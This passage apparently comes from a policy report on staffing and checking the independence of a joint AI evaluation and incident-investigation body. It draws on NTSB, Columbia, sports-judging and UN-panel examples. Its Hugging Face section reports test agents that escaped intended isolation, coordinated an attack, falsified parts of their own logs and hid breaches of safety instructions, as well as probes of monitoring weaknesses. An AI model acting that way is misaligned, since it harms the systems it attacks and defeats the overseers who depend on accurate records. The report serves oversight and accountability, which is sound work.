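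A company can retaliate against an evaluator without suing anyone or breaking a contract, for example by narrowing the next assessment. Transluce's six-week pilot begins in early December and should end around mid-January. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so Transluce may be writing its report on OpenAI while negotiating with OpenAI over the next one. Even without a threat, Transluce's staff could notice that the report might affect the negotiations. If OpenAI did narrow the second assessment, outsiders would struggle to tell whether it was retaliating or had ordinary reasons.

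A joint body can protect evaluators better than they can protect themselves, mainly because it can sign the contract with the company. It could agree the full series of assessments with the company before the first result is known, and keep paying evaluators if the company ends an assessment early. Members could promise not to sue over honest reports that follow the agreed methods, and the body could hold a fund for legal costs in case a member sues anyway. The promise should also cover employees who answer an evaluator's questions, but not evaluators who sell secrets or invent results, since companies would have good reason to refuse a promise that protected them.

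## Staffing an incident investigation

A joint body can schedule its tests to suit the staff it has, but an incident may require a full team within days. Evidence can be lost quickly because computers delete old logs automatically, engineers repair the failed systems, and witnesses start to compare memories. The company that holds the evidence has to expect lawsuits, so its lawyers will want to control what it releases. The engineers who understand the failed system best may also have caused the failure. Investigators need their help but can't let them judge what happened.

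The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, has worked with staff from the companies involved in accidents since 1967. They help establish the facts under its direction, and the NTSB then writes the analysis without them.

### How the party system works

The NTSB relies on outside help partly because it is small. According to the NTSB's *The Party System*, about 400 employees handle some 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents and 500 other accidents a year, or roughly six per employee.

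For each investigation, an NTSB employee called the investigator-in-charge chooses which organisations to admit as parties. The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) limits the choice to organisations whose employees, activities or products played a part in the accident and that can supply qualified technical staff. After an airliner crash, these usually include the airline, the manufacturers of the aircraft and engines, and the pilots' union. Only the Federal Aviation Administration has a right to take part. Where practicable, a party may not send anyone who was directly involved in the accident. A manufacturer can therefore send an engineer who knows how a door works, while the mechanic who fitted the door gives evidence as a witness.

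The NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*, which the companies' experts must sign, also bars lawyers and anyone who represents claimants or insurers, because their job is to win a case. Senior executives generally can't attend unless they have technical knowledge the team needs. Each party names a coordinator with enough authority to answer most requests without asking headquarters.

The experts join small groups, each led by an NTSB investigator and responsible for one subject, such as the engines or the maintenance records. They explain how parts work, help examine them, and record what they find in shared field notes. Every member signs the notes before leaving. If the group cannot settle a disagreement, the dissenting member signs anyway and writes down her specific objections. The leader later turns the notes into a factual report, which the experts can comment on but cannot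 block.

A party must give the NTSB everything relevant. Its experts may share what they have learned with colleagues outside the investigation only if the investigator-in-charge agrees, which she may do if the company needs the information to fix a danger. A party that reviews its own conduct must tell her about the review and give her the findings. An AI body would need the same rule, because a developer will almost always start its own investigation first.

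NTSB staff then analyse the evidence without the parties, which can submit their own proposed findings for the public file. The five board members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, vote on the probable cause (NTSB, 2024). Other federal agencies cannot take part in that decision. The NTSB gives a company at least ten days' notice before disclosing information the company has marked as a trade secret. The company can object, but the NTSB can still publish the information if an important finding depends on it.

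A party can lose its status if it disobeys instructions, withholds information, disrupts the investigation or gives investigative information to the press. It then loses its early view of the evidence and its chance to correct the factual record. The NTSB can still get the company's evidence, because it has the power to enter the site, copy records and issue subpoenas.

### Conflicts of interest among the parties

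In the late 1990s the NTSB asked the research organisation RAND to examine its staffing and the party system. RAND's *Safety in the Skies* (2000) described overworked investigators who had little time for training. It also found a conflict of interest built into the party system, because the airlines and manufacturers that helped gather the facts were the likely defendants in later lawsuits. A company's expert could distort the record without lying, for example by suggesting only the tests most likely to clear the company. RAND recommended adding independent experts from places such as universities and government laboratories. It did not recommend abolishing the party system, because the NTSB could not replace the parties' knowledge.

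An investigation from the same decade suggests that this can work. In 1994 a USAir Boeing 737 crashed near Pittsburgh, killing all 132 people aboard. For years it was unclear whether the pilots or the rudder had caused the crash. The NTSB brought in a panel of outside specialists, and tests showed that the rudder's control valve could jam and turn the rudder the wrong way. In 1999 the NTSB concluded that this had most likely happened, although Boeing had put more weight on the crew's actions.

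Boeing also provides the best-known recent example of a sanction. In January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight, and Boeing became a party to the investigation. That June, a Boeing executive briefed reporters on information the NTSB had not released and speculated about the cause. The NTSB kept Boeing as a party but stopped giving the company investigative information that the agency produced, and barred it from questioning other participants at a hearing in August. The NTSB said it would subpoena any further records it needed, and told the Department of Justice about the briefing. It complained, among other things, that Boeing had portrayed the investigation as a search for the individual responsible, when its purpose was to find the cause.

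A voluntary AI body would struggle to copy this sanction. If it cut off a developer, the developer might stop handing over logs, which the body could not subpoena. It could instead require members to deposit money, which they would forfeit if they leaked or withheld evidence. But a company with something serious to hide might prefer to lose the deposit, so deposits would only partly make up for the lack of legal powers.

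### The Columbia board

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. NASA set up an investigation board the same day, under a plan it had prepared after losing Challenger. Harold Gehman, a retired admiral, led the board, and most of its first members were military officers or federal officials. But NASA had written the board's charter and would provide much of its staff and receive its report. Members of Congress questioned whether the board could investigate NASA independently.

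NASA revised the charter over the following weeks. The board gained more control over its staff and the right to publish its report without NASA's approval. It also added members from outside government, including the physicist Douglas Osheroff and the former astronaut Sally Ride, and eventually had 13 members. Gehman asked NASA to reassign managers who had made decisions about the flight and were now supporting the investigation, and NASA did.

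The board still needed help from about 400 NASA engineers, compared with just over 120 staff of its own. Even so, it concluded in August 2003 that NASA's culture had contributed to the accident as much as the foam that struck the wing. This suggests that investigators can use many insiders and still reach a harsh conclusion if outsiders direct the work and publish the result. The board was not fully independent, since NASA paid for the investigation and, according to press reports at the time, the salaries of some outside members. Pressure from Congress probably did much to improve the board's charter, and a private AI body might not face similar pressure.

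### Who investigated the Hugging Face attack

The investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the most detailed AI example so far. OpenAI was testing agents that it had meant to keep apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack. Two reports appeared on 26 August. OpenAI wrote one, and METR and Redwood Research wrote the other together (Fortune, 2026).

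The three-person outside team consisted of Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who worked under contract to METR. They agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July, 16 days after the attack ended. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how a planned two-day visit to OpenAI's premises grew into three visits totaling six days. The team took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC, so it could not have sent such teams to several companies at once for long.

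OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including their raw reasoning, and a copy of the messages the agents had exchanged. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not question the model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI had deactivated. They also could not search the company's systems directly and had to ask OpenAI for any data they wanted.

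This arrangement nearly produced a much weaker report. During the first two visits, the team worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. To check how complete the selection was, the team drew messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They identified 15 messages about the attack but could trace only three. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the selection covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited the team back and supplied a larger set, which the team estimated to contain a little over 90% of the activity on the agents' main message board.

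METR praises OpenAI for sharing more transcripts and does not accuse it of hiding the missing ones. OpenAI had searched for signs of intrusion, and that kind of search can easily miss relevant transcripts. If nobody had checked the selection, readers might have mistaken a minority of the evidence for nearly all of it. An investigation team therefore needs someone who can design such a check and who joins before the company chooses the first batch of logs.

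The team also had far too much to read. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens. Even at an average of one million, 1,300 transcripts would contain 1.3 billion tokens. A person reading 20,000 tokens an hour, eight hours a day, would need about 8,100 working days, or more than 30 years. So the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading and checked what they could by hand.

Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. METR reports that they made errors, tended to accept the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading, and could have misled the investigators without anyone noticing. The team found no specific case of lying. A joint body could reduce this risk by having a second model from another developer read a sample of the same logs. To protect the company's secrets, the body should run that model on its own computers,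 which probably means choosing a model that others are allowed to download.

### What the two reports covered

The outside team answered seven questions, mostly about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, and whether they cooperated or concealed their actions. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the nature of the test had contributed to the misconduct. It also set the investigation period, from 26 June to 13 July. The team did not assess the company's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs.

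OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* covered more than METR's team did. It reconstructed the attack, explained why safeguards had failed, and described changes to prevent another. The security firm CrowdStrike advised OpenAI and helped to check key findings, and OpenAI (2026) said that its Safety and Security Committee oversaw the review. But METR's team did not see the report before publication and had not agreed to check its claims. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI traced the behaviour that led to the attack back to May, more than a month before the period that the outside team could examine. Readers mainly had OpenAI's own account of how the problem developed and whether the repairs would work.

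OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the outside report except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. METR states that OpenAI made no other cuts that mattered to the conclusions, except where the report notes them.

METR also disclosed a subtler pressure on its investigators, who knew that a report that embarrassed OpenAI might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. This affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and agreeing cuts, though they stood by their substantive conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing the pressure, but it is another reason for a joint body to guarantee access in its charter.

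On 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter asking OpenAI whether it had restricted METR's and Redwood's access to any information. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams argued that no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the attack. They wanted a federal body that could compel documents and testimony and work with outside experts such as METR. Such a body would solve the access problem but would have to recruit from the same small group of specialists.

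### METR's proposals for outside investigations

On 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR published proposals for much broader investigations. The Decoder describes two areas of work. The first is establishing what happened, including which models took part, under what conditions, which safeguards were active, and whether the agents deceived people or might have done something worse in other circumstances. The second is finding the root cause, for example by tracing the behaviour to particular training runs, and judging whether the developer's planned remedies would address it.

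METR accepted that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggested that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner. The investigation of OpenAI was a narrower one. Six of its seven questions closely matched ones in the proposals, but it left out the root cause, whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have gone further. A related three-week project followed, in which one employee each from METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's internal monitoring of agents and found several new weaknesses. METR published the results in October.

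A joint body could divide its investigations the same way. A small team could publish the sequence of events within a few weeks, and a second phase could examine training and remedies. The second phase would be harder to staff, because far fewer people can connect an agent's behaviour to its training than can read its logs, and most of them work for developers. It would also require access to some of a company's most valuable secrets. The body should agree both phases with its members in advance, because a company that gets through the first report without serious harm will have little reason to volunteer for the second phase.

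### Regulators and lawsuits

Outside investigators can become a source of evidence for the authorities. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over risks to consumers, CBS News reported. A Reuters story published by CNA cited an unnamed source who said the agency planned to demand information and testimony from AI developers and the evaluator METR. Capelouto and Gold (2026) also named METR in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*.

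METR's inclusion in the FTC inquiry is less certain than the inquiry itself. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reported in October that the agency had confirmed subpoenas to the two developers. Demands to third-party AI companies would reportedly come later. The published reports do not establish that METR has received a demand or that the FTC suspects it of anything, since an investigator may receive one simply because it holds useful documents.

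The possibility that a court or regulator will obtain interview notes affects what witnesses will say. If an engineer admits a mistake to a safety investigator, the government may later use her words in a case against her employer, or a plaintiff may use them in a lawsuit against her. Congress has partly solved this problem for the NTSB by barring the use of its reports as evidence in suits for damages, although litigants can still use the underlying facts. A private body cannot give itself that protection. It should tell witnesses about this risk before each interview and keep its dealings with the authorities separate from the interviews.

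### A team for an incident involving two labs

Suppose an agent built by Lab A breaks into a customer's computers with the help of an agent built by Lab B. Each lab blames the other's safeguards, holds part of the evidence, and doesn't want the other to see how its models work. A team of ten could handle such a case at the start.

| Role | May see | Signs |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral lead | Everything | The scope, any early warning and the final report |
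| Four lab specialists, two per lab | Their own lab's evidence, plus extracts from the other lab that the lead approves | The factual notes, with any objections |
| Three analysts without conflicts | All the evidence, but not the names of confidential witnesses | The analysis, with any dissent |
| Record keeper | All the evidence, for storage and copying | A list of the evidence and an estimate of what is missing |
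| Regulator liaison | The signed factual notes and approved warnings, but no interview notes | Every document sent to an authority |

The lead should have no ties to either lab or to their main competitors. She decides which questions to ask and can widen the period under investigation if the evidence points to earlier events. Since she can see everything, both labs should know her name and have a chance to object to a real conflict of interest before any incident.

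Each lab supplies two specialists who did not build, run or approve the system that failed. They explain the logs, help reconstruct the timeline and challenge mistakes in the other lab's account. As in the NTSB's groups, they sign the statement of facts and record any objections. They do not see the draft analysis or vote on it, because harm done by party appointees is much harder to correct when they are decision-makers. Each lab can submit a written interpretation, which the body publishes with the report after removing real secrets.

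The labs' specialists will be tempted to report back to their employers. Until the factual phase ends, they may report only urgent flaws, in wording the lead has approved. A specialist from Lab A who needs to understand Lab B's system should receive the relevant extract, with design details removed. Aircraft investigators have an easier task because an airline and an engine manufacturer seldom sell competing products.

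Employees who took part in the events are witnesses. Federal rules let anyone the NTSB interviews bring one representative, who may be a lawyer but may not argue for the interests of the witness's employer. An AI body should copy this rule, because after OpenAI's dismissals, an engineer is unlikely to speak freely with the company's lawyer beside her.

The three analysts interpret the facts. At least one should know how to read agents' logs, and another should be a statistician who can test whether the evidence is complete. The third could come from a different safety field, because a former accident investigator may notice a weak chain of command that AI specialists take for granted. The analysts write their first assessments separately, before the labs' submissions arrive.

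The record keeper should start work first, preferably within a day. She copies the logs, computes a digital fingerprint of each file so that anyone can detect later changes, and records every request that a lab refuses or delays. Since some agents in the Hugging Face case falsified small parts of their own records, she should compare logs from several systems when she can. She takes no part in interpreting the evidence, so she has less reason to care which files survive. She also needs strong security, because a body that held two labs' secrets would be a more attractive target than METR, which disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. METR believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

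The liaison deals with regulators, police and prosecutors, and passes on urgent warnings. If one of the labs were Chinese, she might also have to work with officials who use the US-China incident channel. Because she has not read the interviews, she cannot reveal them by accident or under friendly pressure. A valid subpoena could still force the body to hand over its files, so keeping her separate from the team only partly protects witnesses.

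The body would need some spare staff even if incidents were rare. If four incidents a year occurred at random times, and each took eight weeks to investigate, two or more investigations would overlap about 13% of the time. The body should therefore have a second lead and a second record keeper ready. The analysts could normally work on planned tests and move to investigations when needed, though some of those tests would then run late.

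### When the only expert works for a rival

The only outsiders who understand a failed component may work for a competitor. Suppose Lab A's agent relied on an unusual memory system, and the only engineer outside Lab A who has built one works at Lab C. Lab C was not involved in the incident, but it would gain if customers left Lab A.

The lead should first look for someone who left Lab C long enough ago, an academic who has studied similar systems, or a government specialist who could learn enough in a week. If she finds nobody, she can use the engineer as an expert witness. The engineer stays on Lab C's payroll and answers written questions about selected extracts. The engineer does not join the analysts, see the draft or sign the conclusions. Afterwards, the engineer should face the same six-month restriction on her work at Lab C as a returning secondee.

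Her evidence can still be valuable, but the lead can rely on it much more if it clears Lab A than if it blames Lab A. Suppose there is an even chance that the memory system was at fault, and that she and a neutral expert would each recognise a real fault 90% of the time. Because she works for a rival, she would also wrongly report a fault 40% of the time when there was none, compared with 10% for the neutral expert. If she reports a fault, the chance that there is one rises to only 69%, compared with 90% after a neutral expert's report. If she clears the system, the chance that it was sound rises to 86%, close to the 90% after a neutral expert clears it.

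If the engineer reports a fault, Lab A's specialists should be able to reply in writing, and the analysts should look for a test that does not depend on her judgement. They might ask Lab A to rerun the memory system under the same conditions while the record keeper watches. The lead could also mix in a few extracts from other incidents whose causes the body already knows, with the companies' names removed, to see how often the engineer reports faults that are not there. If no test is possible and the finding depends only on her judgement, the report should call it unconfirmed and name her employer.

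## Checking whether the body is independent in practice

A body is independent on paper if its charter, funding, appointment rules and contracts keep the parties from controlling it. Outsiders can check this by reading the documents, if the body publishes them. It is independent in conduct if it reaches and publishes the same findings whichever party they hurt. Outsiders cannot observe this directly, because they can see what the body published, when, and who dissented, but not the inquiry that the head decided against or the sentence that an evaluator left out to avoid an argument.

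A body can be independent in practice without being formally independent, or the reverse. NASA paid for the Columbia investigation, but the investigation board still blamed NASA's culture. The PCAOB had strict rules about its board, yet some of its staff leaked inspection plans to KPMG.

### Six checks

Outsiders can make six checks. The first needs only public documents, while the last needs the body's full cooperation. Each can raise a false alarm, so the body should publish enough detail for readers to tell whether a warning sign has an innocent explanation.

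**Published terms and declarations.** A reader should be able to find out who supplies the body's money, models and computing, on what conditions, and what interests its members have declared. It is a warning sign if the body names its funders without giving amounts, or says only that its members have no conflicts. But a new body may not have finished its paperwork, and privacy law may limit what it can publish about a person's finances. Checking again a year later helps, because a body that was merely slow should have filled the gaps by then. Undisclosed terms are common. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined the schemes through which companies gave African AI projects computing or access to models. None of the commercial schemes disclosed its rules on what researchers could publish, so outsiders cannot tell whether those rules are generous.

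The body should log every redaction a company requests, the company's reason and the body's decision. Readers should worry if the body grants nearly every request, or if one company gets far more redactions than the others. But the company may have asked only for reasonable redactions, or its system may contain more trade secrets, so readers should give more weight to redactions marked as weakening a conclusion than to counts. A log with no requests can also be a warning sign, since evaluators may have learned to leave out whatever the company would object to.

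**Dissents.** A mixed panel that never disagrees in public may be pressuring its minority, but it may also have had easy cases or settled its disagreements by running another test. A lack of dissent is more notable over many cases. Peinhardt and Miller found a dissent in 14% of investment arbitrations. A panel with the same rate would have a 22% chance of deciding ten cases without a dissent, but only about a 1% chance of deciding thirty without one. Dissents that always favour the side that appointed the dissenter are a separate warning sign, although the dissenter may be the only member who understands that side's evidence.

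Critical reports may take longer to appear than favourable ones, and some may come out only after the company has released the model. Such delays can suggest company influence, but serious findings also need more checking, and a company may need time to repair a flaw that attackers could use. The body can help readers judge the cause by publishing the date on which each stage ended. Suppose favourable reports take 20 days and critical ones take 60. The delay is probably innocent if evaluators spent the extra 40 days repeating tests, but the body has more to explain if the draft was waiting for its head or the company's lawyers to review it.

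**Staff movement.** It is suspicious if several evaluators join a lab soon after judging its models leniently, but there may be an innocent explanation, since labs recruit from a small field and want the best evaluators. To help tell the difference, the body can compare the scores each leaver gave her future employer's models in her last year with her colleagues' scores for the same models. If half the body's new recruits come from one lab, that lab may be gaining influence, or it may just have closed a team. Only a few people will move each year, so this check will seldom prove anything by itself.

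**Second scoring.** The body can ask reviewers with no tie to any lab to rescore a random sample of its reports. This resembles the back-checks in Gujarat, except that the second reviewer repeats a judgement instead of a measurement. The second reviewer should see the same evidence as the first but not the first score. If reviewers with ties to a lab are consistently more lenient than unaffiliated ones, they may be biased, or they may know more about the systems, for example that an alarming line in a log is harmless.

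A single disagreement is weak evidence of bias, because scorers often disagree for reasons unrelated to loyalty. Adan and colleagues report that in a 2025 test of AI agents by several governments' institutes, automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers between 15% and 41% of the time, depending on the scoring model. To detect bias, the body has to average over many cases, and researchers who study sports judges have developed ways to do this.

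### What sports judges reveal about bias

In ski jumping and figure skating, several judges from different countries score the same performance, so researchers can compare the score from an athlete's compatriot with the other judges' scores without having to know how good the performance was.

An AI body could check for bias by comparing how a former OpenAI employee scores OpenAI's models, relative to her colleagues, with how she scores other developers' models. Ski jumping scores can be checked the same way. Suppose a Norwegian judge gives a Norwegian jumper 18.5 points for style, while the other four judges average 18.0. She might be favouring a compatriot, or she might be generous to everybody. If she usually scores foreign jumpers 0.2 points above her colleagues, the remaining 0.3 points are a possible sign of bias. One jump proves nothing, but random disagreements largely cancel out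 over thousands of jumps.

*Ski Jumping Judging Bias* (2022) summarises a study of about 15,000 jumps between the 2010/11 and 2016/17 seasons. Judges gave their compatriots significantly higher scores, and the bias was larger among judges from more corrupt countries, though this does not mean that judges took bribes. The bias was 0.22 points for Russian judges, according to Science Norway. This is small on a 20-point scale, but the standard deviation of judges' scores for the same jump is only about 0.3 points.

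In *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right*, the economist Eric Zitzewitz (2014) found that the way a sport chooses its judges matters a great deal. Ski jumping's international federation picks the Olympic judges and tends to pick the least biased ones, whereas in figure skating, national federations chose the judges and tended to pick the most biased. Judges seemed to respond to these incentives. Ski-jumping judges showed less favouritism in minor contests than in major ones, apparently because they did not want to lose their chance of judging at the Olympics. Skating judges showed more favouritism in minor contests, perhaps under pressure from their federations.

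In ski jumping, the other judges slightly lowered their scores for an athlete who had a compatriot on the panel, which cancelled the advantage. In figure skating, the other judges raised their scores, and this accounted for most of the benefit of having a compatriot on the panel. Zitzewitz took this as evidence that skating judges traded votes. The later ski-jumping study found no significant change in scores for jumpers with a compatriot on the panel. This fits the view that ski-jumping judges do not trade votes, but it does not clearly support the idea that they correct one another.

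Vote trading is a problem for second scoring, because colleagues who go along with a biased reviewer hide her bias. If everyone on a panel scores a lab's model 5 points too leniently, a comparison within the panel will show no gap. The second reviewers therefore need to come from outside the body, or at least have no future cases in which they might want a favour returned.

### Anonymous judges

Figure skating also provides evidence on whether reviewers should be anonymous. The Christian Science Monitor's *How biases can help with decisions* recounts that a French judge at the 2002 Winter Olympics said her national federation had pressured her to favour a Russian pair over a Canadian one. The International Skating Union then stopped revealing which judge had given which score, arguing that this would discourage vote trading because a judge could secretly break a deal. A secret ballot protects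 voters from bribery and threats for much the same reason.

Anonymity also made it harder for outsiders to detect bias, and Zitzewitz found that the bias grew by about 20% after judging became anonymous. The union changed the scoring system during the same period, so anonymity may not explain all of the increase. The union randomly discarded the scores of three of the twelve judges. When a Yale statistician noticed that this had changed who won a medal in one case, the union apparently responded by scrambling the order of the scores on its published sheets.

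The union ended judges' anonymity two years after the 2014 Olympics, according to Eurosport's *Despite reforms, figure skating battles scoring flaws*. Dumoulin and Mercier note in *Accuracy and National Bias of Figure Skating Judges* that it later suspended two Chinese judges whom it suspected of favouring Chinese skaters at the 2018 Games. Their paper presents statistical methods for monitoring judges' accuracy and national bias.

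An AI evaluator has more to fear from publicity than a skating judge, because she may later need a job at a company she has criticised. A joint body could give each reviewer a permanent code and publish her scores and ties to labs under it. Outsiders could then measure bias without knowing her name. Some people would still guess who she was because the field is so small, so the body might have to describe her ties broadly, such as "former employee of a member company".

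### How many reports the body needs

Suppose reviewers with ties to a lab score its models 4 points more leniently, on average, than unaffiliated reviewers who read the same reports. The gap has a standard deviation of 12 points across reports. The uncertainty in the average gap, called the standard error, is 12 divided by the square root of the number of reports.

Researchers conventionally call a gap statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. The table uses these invented figures and assumes that the reports are independent of one another. The last column allows for the gap in a given sample being larger or smaller than 4.

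| Reports scored twice | Standard error | A 4-point gap in standard errors | Chance of finding a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 25% |
| 60 | 1.55 | 2.6 | 73% |
| 95 | 1.23 | 3.2 | 90% |

With 15 reports, the body would miss a real bias about three times in four. It should therefore publish the range of gaps that fit the data rather than announce that it has found no bias. If the observed gap were 4 points, that range would run from about −2 to +10 points, which includes both no bias and a very serious one.

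A body that made 24 assessments a year and scored every one twice would need two and a half years to reach 60 reports. It could get the same precision sooner by making the scores more consistent. If clearer scoring rules cut the standard deviation from 12 to 6, 15 reports would give the same standard error as 60 at the old standard deviation. Splitting each report into several scores would help less than it seems to, because a reviewer who is lenient on one part of a report will probably be lenient on the rest.

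If the body tests ten unbiased reviewers separately at the 5% significance level, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will look biased by luck. A significant result should therefore lead to a closer look at that reviewer's reports, not to dismissal.

Even a large and reliable gap does not show which group is right, since the unaffiliated reviewers may be too harsh. The body could include a few cases with known answers, such as a model that researchers have trained to deceive its testers, and see which group judges them more accurately.

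### Who can repeat the test

An evaluation's scores don't show who chose the test or who could run it again. Adan and colleagues propose a framework for these questions called PAAI, for power, access, adequacy and independence. Power covers who designs an evaluation and who controls the computing, data, money and models it needs. Access covers the terms on which others supply those resources. An evaluation is adequate if it is rigorous and suits the place where people will use the AI system. Evaluators are independent if they can choose what to test, run the test, publish the results and continue their work without anyone else's approval.

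The two parts of power give four possible positions.

| | Evaluator controls the resources | Others control the resources |
|---|---|---|
| **Evaluator designs the test** | Constrained independence, limited mainly by money | Dependent innovation |
| **Others design the test** | Execution without design | Extractive collaboration |

Adan and colleagues applied the framework to 12 African AI evaluation projects. Only two reached a high level of independence, and both controlled their design and their resources. One of them, by the Ugandan organisation Sunbird AI, used only about 20 hours of processor time under a foundation grant, so independence need not be expensive. Projects that controlled only their design reached partial independence at most. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this result is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of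 independence.

They also examined three joint tests by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which are closer to the work of a joint body. In the July 2025 test of AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. But Singapore's institute ran them on its own platform, supplied the scoring instructions and led the analysis. The report lists Kenyan staff as co-authors, so a reader who saw only the author list might think every member could have done the work alone.

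National wealth does not fully explain the difference. There is also no record of Canada running a model in any of the three exercises, while Australia ran its own tests in two of them. The public reports do not show whether Canada or Kenya wanted to run models, and they may omit some of the smaller participants' work.

The framework includes a checklist of five conditions for joint tests. Each member should lead part of the work, including its scoring. Each should also have direct access to the models, under written terms that last several years. The tasks should reflect risks in members' own countries, and any automated scorer should work in each language. Members should be free to publish separately and to keep using the tools they helped build. Kenya's role met three of the five conditions in part and none in full.

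An AI body run by companies could use the same checklist and also ask whether it could repeat a test if the company that supplied the model or the computing withdrew. METR would probably not get full marks, since free credits from a provider count as only partial control under the framework. Philanthropic grants, however, count as the evaluator's own resources for as long as they last. The framework does not cover legal protection for evaluators.

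### The dispute over the UN's scientific panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence about AI and does not test models, but it faces the same questions about independence. The UN General Assembly created it in August 2025 and later appointed its 40 members for three years. Before the appointments, three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, according to the UN's *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. At a UN press conference, Secretary-General António Guterres said that members would serve in a personal capacity, "independent of any government, company, or institution".

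Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that, at the appointment vote, Britain called trust in the panel's independence essential to its legitimacy, and Ukraine saw a possible conflict of interest in an expert nominated by Russia. The founding resolution did not set out how the panel would adopt its rules of procedure. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* reports that, by contrast, a plenary of member states decides such rules, including those on conflicts of interest, for the UN-backed panels on climate change and biodiversity.

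The UN Scientific Panel on AI published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. A week later, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued that the report had not shown the panel to be independent of either industry or states. Their paper, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026), noted that the report named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gave no amounts or conditions, and included no declarations of members' interests. They said that this was "not evidence of capture", but objected that readers had no way to check.

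They asked whether governments could filter the panel's conclusions, as they can when approving the climate panel's summaries line by line. They also criticised the report for presenting a smooth consensus with only a note that "no member endorses every point". They thought it was inconsistent for the report to warn about developers assessing their own systems while relying heavily on developers' evidence.

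Tucker and colleagues note that the European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of members' declarations of interests, while the climate panel keeps its members' declarations confidential and has a standing committee review them. Each expert on the European Union's AI panel makes a public declaration, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to publish full declarations too. They also want recusal rules, a record of disagreements, pooled funding and a firewall between the scientists and the secretariat.

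The critics have ties of their own, which they and their publisher disclosed. Virginia Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published the article, has received money from the Omidyar Network. The critics may also oversimplify when they place the secretariat inside the UN's digital technology office, because Guterres said that two other UN agencies would also supply staff, coordinated by his technology envoy.

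The panel does not appear to have answered these criticisms point by point. The closest thing to a reply came from the UN, after a newspaper investigated the panel's ties to donors who had funded OpenAI and Anthropic. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the UN acknowledged conflicts of interest. That phrase could cover anything from a hidden payment to an old grant that a member had already declared, so the acknowledgement does not show whether anyone's judgement suffered.

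The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has published findings that AI developers are unlikely to welcome, which is some evidence of its independence. On 21 September it released a brief on the Hugging Face attack, which the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises. The brief found that basic security practices had been overlooked, and that current training methods can lead agents to break safety instructions knowingly and hide what they did.

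But the brief addresses only part of the criticism. Tucker and colleagues had also asked why the July report put catastrophic risk ahead of harms that AI already causes, and pointed out that this matched the research interests of some prominent members. A brief about losing control of AI could reflect the same interests, or simply the importance of the attack. It is also weak evidence of independence from states, because its main target was a company. A finding that embarrassed Germany, Japan or Spain would be stronger evidence.
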